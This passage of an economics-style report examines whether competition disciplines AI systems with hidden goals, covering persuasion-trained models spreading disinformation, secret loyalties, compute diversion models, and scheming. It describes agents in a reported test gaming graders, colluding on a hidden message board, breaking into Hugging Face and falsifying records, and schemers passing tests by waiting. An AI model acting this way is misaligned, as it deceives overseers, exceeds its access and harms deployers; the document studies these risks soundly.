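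In other cases the customers themselves are deceived. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories that would win over an audience. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. The training then reinforced the more popular version. In the variant with the larger average gains, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say.

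El and Zou then ran each trained model against its untrained version. They measured the gain as the trained model's win rate in percentage points above 50, since evenly matched models would each win 50% of the time. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked each message against the source material for misconduct.

| Arena | Model | Gain | Misconduct | Before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
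| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media increased too, but stayed below 2% of posts. All this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

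In one sales pitch, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that this detail was invented. Real people also preferred the trained version of Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

Some relative increases were large, such as the near-tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media, but most absolute changes were about one message in a hundred or less. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but hardly sold any better, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, so the experiment does not show that dishonesty made the models more popular or persuasive. A safer conclusion is that training a model to please an audience does not discourage falsehoods the audience cannot detect, and often makes them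 more common.

Nobody gave these models a hidden goal. Their misconduct came from the competition itself, so a rival under the same pressure would probably behave the same way, and switching would not help the customer.

### Competition among differently biased models

Competition can work much better when providers are biased in different directions. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user can then do almost as well as with a perfectly aligned model, even though no provider shares the user's aims.

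In their model, each provider cares about what the user ends up doing, and it releases an AI model designed to influence that choice. The user works out how each AI model behaves and makes the best use of what is available. Let *u* be the user's utility from an action in given circumstances, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the providers' utilities from the same action. The theorem requires weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

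|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every set of circumstances. In words, some weighted average of the providers' aims has to come within *ε* of the user's aims. If it does, then in any equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its model alone, the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would provide minus 2*ε*.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who takes advice from models made by rival drug companies. Suppose makers A, B and C sell one drug each, and each drug is best for a third of patients. The best drug gives a patient a benefit of 80 and the other two give 50. Each maker cares about patients as much as the doctor does, but also gains 45 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug, whichever model recommended it.

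Every prescription gives the extra 45 to exactly one of the three makers, so their average utility is always the patient's benefit plus 15. Setting *c* to −15 makes this average match the doctor's aims exactly, so *ε* is zero.

| Model the doctor uses | Patient's benefit | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A's drug | 60 | 105 | 60 | 60 |
| Always recommends the best drug | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

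Maker A wants the doctor to use the first model, but B can raise its own payoff from 60 to 95 by releasing the second, because the doctor will switch to it. The same reasoning rules out every other biased outcome. The makers' payoffs always add up to three times the patient's benefit plus 45. If the benefit is below 80, the total is below 285, so at least one maker gets less than 95 and would gain by offering the honest model.

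This argument fails if all the makers share a bias. Suppose the three makers also jointly own a company that sells scans, and a quarter of the doctor's patients need only rest, which gives them a benefit of 80. A scan lowers that benefit to 50 because of the expense and worry, but gives each maker an extra 60. Each maker therefore gets 110 when such a patient has a scan and 80 when the patient rests. If all three models recommend scans, no maker gains by offering a more honest model, and the average benefit across the doctor's patients falls from 80 to 72.5.

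No choice of weights can fix this, since every maker's utility is biased towards scans by the same 60 points. The smallest possible *ε* is 30, so the theorem guarantees only that the doctor will get within 60 points of what an aligned model would provide. A fourth maker would not help if it also owned part of the scan company. AI developers may share biases of this kind. For example, all of them could gain if users relied on AI for more of their decisions or opposed regulation of the industry.

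The theorem also assumes that the doctor can tell how good each model is. If the benefit is the percentage of patients who recover, a standard calculation shows that the doctor would need about 80 patients per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that cures 60% and one that cures 80%. If the biased model cured 78% instead of 60%, the doctor would need about 6,500 patients per model, because small shortfalls are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, as in the noisy readings that Ely and Szentes modelled. Few doctors could run that comparison, though a hospital network might.

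Collina and colleagues tested whether averages of biased models come closer to people's aims than single models do. They created 100 versions of one language model by giving it differently worded instructions to rate films as an average viewer would, then compared the results with real viewers' ratings. The best weighted average had 71% less squared error than the best single version. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the choice of weights mattered. The remaining error would include any bias shared by all 100 versions, which could be substantial because they all used the same model.

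They also simulated small markets with up to six providers. Users did at least as well as the theorem predicts and usually better, and in most cases much of the improvement came from adding a second provider. But Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. Working out the equilibrium of such a game can be too hard even for a computer, and real users do not use every answer perfectly.

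### Personalized models

Real providers serve many users who want different things. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) compare providers that can give each user a different version of their model with providers that must release one version for everybody.

With personalized models, a similar condition protects every user, namely that some weighted average of what the providers want from that user must be close to what the user wants. Each user then gets nearly the benefit of an aligned model that knows whatever those providers all know. With one shared model, all the users can still learn nothing useful even when the same condition holds.

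A simplified version of their example has two providers and two clients. Each client wants to decide correctly, and does nothing if it lacks information. Provider 1 gains 1 if client 1 decides correctly and 2 if client 2 does nothing. Provider 2 has the opposite preferences.

| Who receives useful information | Provider 1's payoff | Provider 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither client | 2 | 2 |
| Only client 1 | 3 | 0 |
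| Only client 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Both clients | 1 | 1 |

A provider with one public model must inform both clients or neither, so both providers prefer to stay silent. With personalized models, provider 1 can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by informing client 1 alone. Provider 2 then informs client 2, and both clients get what they need, although both providers would have been better off if both had stayed silent. Collina and colleagues compare this with an older result that firms compete more fiercely for each customer when they can set a separate price for each one.

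Public models can serve every user well under stricter conditions. For example, it is enough that some providers' aims are weighted combinations of what users want and that those providers can reveal everything they know. But one new user with different aims can undo this protection. With personalized models, existing users keep their guarantee when someone new joins.

Personalization could make a hidden goal harder to notice. The theorem assumes that users can judge the version they receive, but a reviewer who tests a personalized model mainly learns how it treats reviewers. Two customers who compare answers also cannot easily tell whether the differences reflect their own preferences or the provider's.

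### Loyalty to one person

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call an AI model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person or organization and this is not disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. The beneficiary could be a government or an executive at the company that made the model. Kwon and colleagues think that market pressure and public scrutiny may deal with loyalties that a developer discloses, but that secret ones need technical defences. Outside audits can miss a deliberately planted loyalty.

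They mention a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Users soon noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it first search for Musk's posts on the subject.

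xAI said that it had not intended this. According to the company, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but it knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Within days, xAI changed the model's standing instructions to tell it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Willison also thought that the behaviour was probably unintended, because he found nothing in the instructions that asked for it.

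If xAI's explanation is right, Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* would not count this as a secret loyalty, because its definition requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame, but a user who wanted an independent answer got Musk's view either way.

Grok displayed its searches, which is how users noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions. If the model had learned those opinions in training and repeated them without searching, Willison would have seen only a one-word answer. xAI also acted after public criticism, well before lost sales could have appeared in its accounts.

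Rival developers have no reason to share a loyalty to Musk, just as they have no reason to share the bias that Finke and Casper describe, so a user who objects to his influence can switch to a competitor. But the user first has to know about the loyalty, which is even harder if it affects only a few answers a year.

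## AI agents that divert computing capacity inside a firm

A deployer pays for computing capacity by the hour, so an agent's unauthorized use has a measurable cost. How much an agent can take depends on its agency rent. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether agency rents will grow as AI improves.

### The dispute over agency rents

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI systems will increasingly pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people want, and that some may seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear implies enormous agency rents, and that he could not find such rents in the large economic literature on agents who fail their principals.

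Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the work agents do. Suppose an agent could create 100 of value for its principal, but 10 is lost to rents because the principal cannot observe everything. If a better agent could create 200 and the loss rises to 20, the principal keeps 180 instead of 90. Hanson lists conditions that make agents costlier, such as hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily, but he does not include intelligence. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still predict modest rents.

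But most of these models also assume a perfectly rational principal who knows every action the agent could take and can rely on courts to enforce the contract. They are therefore little help in understanding cases where an agent thinks of something its owner never considered. Small changes in assumptions, such as how effort affects results, can also change their conclusions a great deal. Existing models therefore give no firm prediction of how large AI agents' rents will be.

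Christiano's fear also does not depend on unusually large rents. If agents took 3% of every firm's computing each year and could save what they gained, no firm would lose much in any one year, but the agents' holdings would grow. The harm would come later, from how the agents used those holdings, which agency models do not cover.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, agree with Hanson that principal-agent theory applies to AI agents. They give three reasons why a supervisor knows less than the AI agent it supervises. The agent reads material that the supervisor never sees, its behaviour is hard to work out from its internal parameters, and the reasoning it reports may be incomplete. They call the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the actual outcome "agency loss". A principal can suffer this loss even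 when the agent gains nothing, for example if the agent spends 15 processor-hours on a useless calculation.

Firms often deal with agency problems among managers by tying pay to results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that this remedy "has no purchase" on AI agents. A deployer can still decide how much an agent may do without approval. More freedom saves time on reviews but allows more actions to go wrong.

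Payment can still influence whoever supplies the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that billing for computing effort creates a severe incentive problem, since the supplier may earn more by using more computation. It studies contracts that tie payment to results and calculates how large the supplier's share must be before the supplier chooses a different language model for the job. In tests based on six pairs of open models, simple learning programs acting as buyer and supplier settled close to the predicted contracts. Such a contract can discourage a supplier from padding its bills, but it does not remove a goal that the supplier doesn't know its model has.

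### When copies compete and when they cooperate

Suppose a job needs 85 processor-hours, but only the agent knows this. The agent asks for 100, which leaves it 15 spare hours as rent. The deployer can reduce this rent by checking the work more closely or by asking another agent for an offer.

| Other agent available | Hours the deployer grants | Hours to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 15 |
| A different agent that needs 90 | 90 | 5 |
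| An exact copy that competes | 85 | 0 |
| An exact copy that cooperates | 100 | 15 |

Easy copying should therefore lower rents. A firm may need years to train a replacement for a skilled employee, but it can start another copy of a model in minutes. The copy can do the job in the same 85 hours, so neither has an advantage it could use to demand more.

Competition between copies of a model limits diversion only if each copy wants the spare computing hours for itself. Two employees compete because each wants their own pay. But if two copies both want to mine cryptocurrency for the same account, it makes no difference which one gets the hours, and undercutting the other would only leave fewer hours for mining. Copies that each care about their own test score have more reason to compete.

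Copies of a model may also fail to compete even if they have no agreement or shared goal. Given the same job description, they will probably make similar estimates and ask for similar numbers of hours. A deployer can get a more independent offer from another developer's model, though that model may have learned similar habits.

### How wages restrain diversion

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which many small, identical firms give computing capacity to AI agents. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. In his model, the market restrains agents mainly by changing wages, and no firm loses customers or closes.

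Events happen in this order:

1. Each agent receives capacity *A*. It uses *a* for the firm's work and diverts *b* = *A* − *a* to an unauthorized task.
2. The owner hires workers to use with the remaining *a*. Output is *zL*^*ℓ* × *a*^*γ*, where *z* is productivity and *L* is labour. The exponents *ℓ* and *γ* measure how much output responds to labour and useful computing.
3. A disaster affecting every firm may destroy part of the economy's income. It is more likely if agents have diverted more capacity in total.

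The agent values the firm's profit, *Π*, and a proxy score, which is an apparent achievement that the owner would not choose to reward. Pinter's example is passing a software test without solving the problem the test was meant to check. The agent chooses *b* to maximize

*m* × *Π*(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* × ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀),

where *m* is the share of profit the agent expects to survive a possible disaster. The weight *ψ* measures how much the agent values the proxy score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly additional diversion becomes less rewarding.

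An agent that diverts some capacity stops when the last unit is equally valuable in either use. The first-order condition is

*m* × *Π*′(*a*) = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*),

where *Π*′(*a*) is the profit from one more unit of useful computing. The agent diverts nothing if even the first diverted unit is worth no more to it than the profit lost:

*ψ*/*b*₀ ≤ *m* × *Π*′(*A*).

An agent can therefore have a hidden goal and never act on it. In Pinter's main example, *A* is 1, *ℓ* is 0.4, *γ* is 0.2 and *b*₀ is 0.1. If no other agent diverts anything, extra useful computing adds profit at a rate of 0.2 per unit, so an agent diverts nothing as long as *ψ* is 0.02 or less.

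If many agents divert capacity, firms have less computing left for employees to work with, so they want to hire fewer people. Pinter assumes that the number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job. Lower wages make each remaining unit of computing more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less.

With the numbers in this example, halving useful computing raises the profit from an additional unit by 74%. That profit would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because an additional unit is worth more to a firm that has less computing. The 13% fall in wages accounts for the rest, about a fifth of the increase. Wages fall only when diversion is widespread, so they do not change if one small firm's agent diverts half its capacity.

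### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

The risk of a disaster works in the opposite direction. Pinter assumes that a disaster reduces profits but leaves the agent's proxy score unchanged. If other agents divert more capacity, a disaster becomes more likely, so the agent expects less profit from useful work. The proxy task becomes relatively more attractive, and the agent diverts more too.

Let *X* be total diversion, *ξ* the sensitivity of risk to diversion, and *ρ* the share of income that survives a disaster. The probability of a disaster is

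*q* = 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*),

and the expected surviving share of profit is *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. If the proxy score fell by the same proportion as profit, the risk would no longer encourage diversion.

Pinter sets *ψ* at 0.023, *ξ* at 5 and *ρ* at 0.01, so a disaster destroys 99% of income. The economy then has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of their capacity. In each, all agents divert the amount they expect others to divert.

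| Capacity diverted | Probability of disaster | Expected surviving share of profit | Profit from one more useful unit, without a disaster | The same, allowing for the risk | Output compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.205 | 0.177 | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.284 | 0.051 | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 1.049 | 0.024 | 66% |

If no disaster happens, useful computing is about five times as valuable when agents divert 87% of capacity as when they divert 3%. But at 87%, the agents expect so little of the profit to survive that they find useful work less attractive than at 3%. Their preferences are the same in every row.

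The middle outcome, 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expect diversion to be one percentage point higher than that, their choices make it about 1.4 points higher, and repeating the process takes diversion to 87%. Near 3%, expecting one extra point raises diversion by only about 0.6 points, so the gap shrinks each time. Pinter uses these steps to test stability and does not claim that a real economy would move this way.

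Small differences in how much agents value the proxy score (*ψ*) can also greatly change how much they divert. With the other numbers unchanged, agents divert nothing if *ψ* is below about 0.0167. Between about 0.0167 and 0.02, both zero and high diversion are possible. Above about 0.0272, only high diversion is possible. These results depend on an extreme assumption about risk, under which even 3% diversion brings a 14% chance of losing nearly everything.

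### Investment, common control and paid verification

Pinter also finds that competing firms can install too much computing capacity. In one example with a single industry, they install 1.00 units, although people would be best off with about 0.86. When all firms expand, wages rise and agents divert more, which increases the risk to everyone. Each owner ignores these effects because one firm's contribution to them is tiny.

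The result can differ when there are two industries. If makers of electronic devices expand, software becomes scarcer and its price rises. Agents at software companies then have more reason to do useful work, and agents may divert less computing capacity in total. In that case, a tax on the device makers' computing could make people worse off.

Pinter then supposes that one AI system controls the agents at many firms. Unlike an agent at a single small firm, this common controller is large enough to affect wages and risk. It diverts more because doing so lowers its clients' wage bills. But it also has a reason to divert less, because a disaster would hurt all of its clients. If the controller serves a share *α* of firms, its condition is

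*ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*) = *m* × (*γY*/*a*) × [1 − *αℓ* + *α*(1 − *ℓ*)*ea*/*γ*],

where *Y* is output and *e* is the proportional fall in *m* for each extra unit of diversion. Suppose *ℓ* is 0.4 and a single controller serves every firm. If diversion did not affect risk, the controller would treat useful work as 40% less valuable than independent agents do. That has the same effect as raising *ψ* by two thirds.

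The effect of risk can be stronger. If 90% of capacity is still used productively, common control reduces diversion when diverting another 1% of capacity would lower expected surviving income by more than about 0.15%. In the example with three equilibria, when diversion is near 3%, diverting another 1% lowers that income by about 5%, so a common controller would have a strong reason to limit diversion.

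The comparison only partly fits copies of one model, because Pinter's controller values its clients' profits. Copies that coordinate but do not care about profit would lack that reason to avoid a disaster.

In another extension, owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work that only looks successful. If a firm buys an amount *s* of verification, the agent's weight on the proxy score falls from *ψ* to *ψe*^(−*s*), and the cost rises with the square of *s*. In one example, firms choose *s* = 0.81, which cuts the weight by 56%. Agents still divert 37% of capacity.

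Verification reduces diversion, but whether competing firms buy too little of it depends on whether diversion causes shared risk. When all firms verify more, they produce more and bid up wages, which makes useful computing less profitable. If there were no shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms bought a little less verification. When diversion does cause shared risk, moving a small amount of spending from new capacity to verification makes people better off, because a disaster becomes less likely and output does not fall.

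### Twelve estimates from language models

Nobody has measured the model's inputs, so Pinter asked AI models to estimate them. He collected three assessments from each of four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), though he could not verify the exact versions. He asked them to imagine 10,000 British software firms, each using an AI coding agent for 1,000 hours in a year.

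The models estimated how strongly the agents would value the proxy score, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10% of capacity, and how much income would remain after a disaster. Most answered the question about the proxy score by estimating how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of disaster. Pinter then set *ψ* to reproduce that estimate and used his model to add the effect of the risk.

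| AI model | Estimated diversion without the risk | Calculated diversion with the risk | Calculated probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0–2.0% | 1.0–2.0% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPT | 2.0–2.1% | 2.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Grok | 5.0–6.0% | 5.0–6.1% | 0.4–1.2% |
| Gemini | 4.0–6.5% | 4.1–6.6% | 0.9–1.3% |

The final figures range from 1.0% to 6.6%, but the risk calculation added at most 0.13 percentage points. This shows that the feedback from risk is weak if the models' central estimates are right. The exercise is not evidence that agents divert little, because the low diversion is, as Pinter acknowledges, "largely an input". If a model had estimated 30% without the risk, the calculation would have given at least 30%.

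The estimates are also hard to compare, because some counted cheating on tests inside a firm as diversion while others were about actions that affected shared systems. An AI model with a hidden goal would have a reason to give a low estimate, although nothing in the exercise suggests that any of them did.

The models also supplied 36 scenarios, some much more pessimistic. One implied that agents would divert 32% of capacity, with a 68% chance of disaster, and another implied 62% diversion, with an 83% chance. Pinter also combined values from within one assessor's ranges and found three equilibria, at 0%, 8.5% and 28% diversion. No assessor proposed that combination, and nobody has estimated how likely it is.

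### Testing the model's assumptions

Wages can restrain an agent only if it cares about profit. Pinter suggests that an agent might care because the firm's revenue pays for the computing it runs on. This is more plausible for an agent that works at one firm for years than for one that runs for an afternoon.

The result is sensitive to this assumption. In the example with three equilibria, agents that gave profit 16% less weight would behave as if *ψ* were about 0.027 instead of 0.023. The only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which agents divert about 90% of their capacity. Agents that gave profit no weight would divert all their capacity, however low wages fell.

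Pinter also assumes that the agent's goal is not hidden from the owner, although the owner cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. Owners in the model therefore plan for diversion when they invest, and they can decide whether verification is worth its cost. An owner who wrongly believed that the agent wanted only profit would see no reason to pay for verification, so the model probably overstates how well owners protect themselves.

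A third assumption, that firms cannot switch to another AI provider, could make the model too pessimistic. Pinter names switching as a subject for future research. In the 87% equilibrium, a single firm that switched to an agent that diverted nothing would roughly double its profit before any disaster. In the 35% equilibrium, it would earn about 16% more. If such agents were available, most firms would probably switch, and the equilibria with high diversion would be hard to sustain.

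If agents diverted 3% of computing capacity, however, switching providers would raise the firm's profit by only about 1%. The firm could easily miss a gain that small, and the gain might not cover the cost of switching. Competition between providers would therefore do more to prevent large diversions than small ones, as long as the providers' agents did not share the same goal.

### The Hugging Face incident

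In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But many found ways to communicate with each other and get online, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, all without any human telling them to.

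The agents spent much of their effort on the grading system instead of the tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already found the required answers by cheating. But they believed the grader would also check how they had found the answers, so they kept looking for ways to get the cheating past this check. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

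In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of these had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack arose from an effort to learn how the grader worked.

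This resembles the proxy score in Pinter's model, since the agents valued a score that no longer measured useful work. But many of the agents had little useful work to give up. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. If an agent cannot do its assigned task, the firm loses no output when the agent moves its computing elsewhere, so even a small reward from the proxy task is enough to attract it. Letting agents report that a task is impossible, without penalty, might prevent some diversion more cheaply than closer monitoring.

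The incident also shows that AI agents do not necessarily compete with one another. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks, because the results could help other agents cheat. Some agents recruited others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to take these risks. At times, though, agents interfered with one another's work or ignored requests to stop. More than one OpenAI model took part in the cooperation, so a deployer that uses two models from the same developer cannot assume that they will act independently.

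OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. The agents first left messages for one another on May 12, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings. An alert on July 19 led investigators to the agents' activity, almost ten weeks after the first message.

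Some agents were also working on ways to falsify the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had some success, though only in small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, but the same technique could mislead an owner who relied on those records to find diverted computing capacity.

The incident does not show how often agents divert resources in ordinary business use, because OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the tests and many of the tasks were impossible. The 1,200 agents were probably no more than 6% of the total, but they may have used a larger share of the computing, because the agents that drove the incident did an unusually large amount of reasoning.

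OpenAI had not planned for this diversion, and it later delayed some training and committed much more computing capacity to monitoring its agents. In Pinter's terms, it put more resources into verification after discovering the agents' preferences.

### Other measurements

Direct measurements of diverted computing are rare. The coding agent that mined cryptocurrency during training is a clearer case of diversion than the Hugging Face incident, because the agent used processors for something unrelated to its task. But one case is not enough to estimate how common such behaviour is.

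Measurements of ordinary use at least show how much diversion could go unnoticed. *Athanor* (2026) describes AI agents that ran a research project on improving a language model through further training. The project had 3,315 hours of processor time available. Jobs occupied the processors for 93% of that time, but the processors were computing for only about 75% of it. The delays included the time jobs took to start and the time some processors spent waiting for the slowest part of a calculation.

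About 830 hours therefore passed without computing. If agents diverted between 1.0% and 6.6% of the available time, as in Pinter's exercise, they would use 33 to 220 hours. This could all fit into the idle time without delaying the research. The owner would pay for more electricity, but a manager who judged the project by processor use would see an improvement.

Other experiments study agents that depart from their users' wishes without taking extra computing capacity. *Of Models and Tin-Men*, by Phelps and Ranson (2023), found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes put other aims ahead of their user's in an online shopping task. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes this as a case in which a model's earlier training can override what the user wants now.

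*Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) found that personal AI agents recommended more expensive products to users who seemed wealthier, even when users had asked them not to. The study does not assume that the agents intend this or have goals of their own. A user who follows such advice and buys a $130 product instead of a $100 one loses $30, and that loss would not appear in a log of processor time.

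## Goals that cost little until they are acted on

Some hidden goals can cost a deployer almost nothing for years because they change what a model does only in rare circumstances. A coding model might handle millions of ordinary requests faithfully and put a deliberate flaw only in one bank's payment software. By contrast, an agent that diverts computing capacity every day creates a continuing expense for its deployer.

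### The expected cost of a rare act

Suppose a hidden goal changes a model's behaviour in a share *p* of tasks and costs the developer *L* in lost profit each time. Its average cost per task is

*p* × *L*.

Suppose a hidden goal leads the model to depart from its instructions in one task in a million, and each departure costs the developer $1,000 in refunds and lost business. Customers pay $1 a task, of which 20 cents is economic rent. The goal then costs a tenth of a cent per task, or 0.5% of the rent. A developer that handles a billion tasks a year would lose $1 million of its $200 million rent, well below the ceiling set by its margins and outside funding.

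This calculation leaves out harm to people who are not customers. If each departure does them $10 million of damage, the average harm is $10 a task, ten times the price, but the developer still loses only a tenth of a cent a task. Courts could change this by making the developer pay for the damage, which would raise *L* to more than $10 million and the average cost to 50 times the rent. But somebody would first have to trace the damage to the model, and a developer cannot pay more than it owns.

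Stronger competition reduces the rent, which lowers the frequency of departures that the developer can afford:

| Rent per task | Highest affordable frequency |
|---|---|
| 20 cents | 1 task in 5,000 |
| 1 cent | 1 task in 100,000 |
| 0.1 cents | 1 task in 1,000,000 |

Competition would have to remove 99.5% of the rent before it put any pressure on the goal in the example.

Most customers would notice even less than the average suggests. A deployer that gives the model 10,000 tasks a month has an 89% chance of seeing no departure in a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester would need to run about 3 million tasks, which would cost $3 million at the market price. No number of tests would be enough if the model acted only in a situation that the tests left out, such as a war. In that case *p* is zero until the situation arises, and customers learn about the goal from damage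 that leaving the developer can't undo.

### Good performance as a means to another aim

A clerk who plans to rob the safe after becoming manager has a strong reason to be an excellent clerk until then. An employer who promotes the best clerks cannot tell this clerk from one who simply likes the work.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an article on the AI Alignment Forum, applies similar reasoning to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's behaviour, and training strengthens the computations that led to high scores. The article therefore predicts that models will end up with motivations that produce high-scoring behaviour. In the basic version of this account, three kinds of motivation can produce such behaviour equally well.

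| Motivation | Why the model scores well | What it may do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It wants high scores, or continued influence, for their own sake | Keep following whatever earns them |
| Scheming | High scores lead to its release, which serves a long-term goal | Try to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrow aims | Each aim works in the situations that training covered | Depends on the aims, but may be much the same as in training |

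A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that models that behave identically in training can later produce radically different outcomes. Deployers who choose models by price and quality repeat the same kind of selection, so they cannot tell the three apart either.

A model with the aims its developer intended may score lower than models with unintended aims. If 2 of 100 software tests contain mistakes, a model that writes correct code passes 98, while one that works out what the faulty tests accept passes all 100. Developers that compete on test scores have a reason to prefer the second model.

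Developers also test models before releasing them, for example by offering a model a high score for doing something harmful. A model that seeks only high scores accepts, which exposes it, but a schemer that aims to be released refuses, as a well-behaved model would. If developers have no better way to tell schemers from well-behaved models, their tests may remove clumsy schemers and leave competent ones.

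Schemers have disadvantages too. They may mistake a trap for a real opportunity, or give up some reward to pursue their goal in other ways. A schemer that never does anything except earn high scores may also lose its original goal, because training does not reinforce unused parts of the model.

None of this shows that scheming is common. According to the article, training probably won't produce perfectly adapted models, and current ones still behave much as their earlier training on text would suggest. According to the follow-up, the account also leaves out how models might change their goals by reflecting on them, which could be the main influence.

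### The upkeep of a hidden aim

A schemer has to do some reasoning that other models can skip. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) divides this reasoning into three parts. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act. If it also does damage in the meantime, such as inserting flaws into code, it has to avoid getting caught.

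Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computing a model would use to decide to play along. If the model performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them for this decision, it uses about 0.1% of the computing that could have gone to the task. A schemer's goal may, however, take fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to store than a goal like honesty. Carlsmith estimates that this saves no more than a millionth of the model's parameters, and concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the saving. He calls the calculation hazy, partly because a model might do this reasoning alongside its task or remember the conclusion from earlier.

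If the model performs a fixed number of operations on each input, extra reasoning about a hidden goal does not raise the deployer's bill. It slightly lowers quality by using capacity that the task could have used. Suppose the model completes 79.92% of tasks instead of 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a deployer would need a second model that was identical except for the hidden goal, and would need to try about 3.9 million tasks on each. The second model would have to be this similar because ordinary differences between models are much larger than 0.08 percentage points.

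Competition would put little pressure on such a model even if its price rose by the full 0.1%. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold yearly fall in prices, and at that rate prices fall by 0.1% in less than four hours.

Training might be more sensitive than customers to small losses in performance. It consists of millions of small adjustments, each favouring higher scores. Carlsmith considers a case in which 2¹⁰⁰ possible goals lead to scheming for every one that does not. If each adjustment halved the number of remaining candidates, 100 adjustments could offset that ratio. But this requires scheming to lower scores enough to affect training, and Carlsmith thinks a difference of 0.1% could easily get lost among other influences, such as how early the developer stops training. He is more optimistic about training that tolerates very little imperfect performance.

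Developers could also deliberately make hidden goals harder for models to maintain. They could put models under time pressure, limit their computing power, make them plan in text that people can read, or build traps that are harder to tell from real opportunities to act on those goals. Some of these measures would make models less useful, so a developer in close competition has a reason to avoid them.

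Making hidden goals harder to maintain would not affect them all equally. Carlsmith borrows the example of a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can pretend to be loyal by working like everyone else but has to take extra risks to sabotage the bomb. Similarly, a model that waits for a good opportunity takes less risk than one that does damage under supervision. Competition could therefore remove the models that reveal their goals early and leave those that wait.

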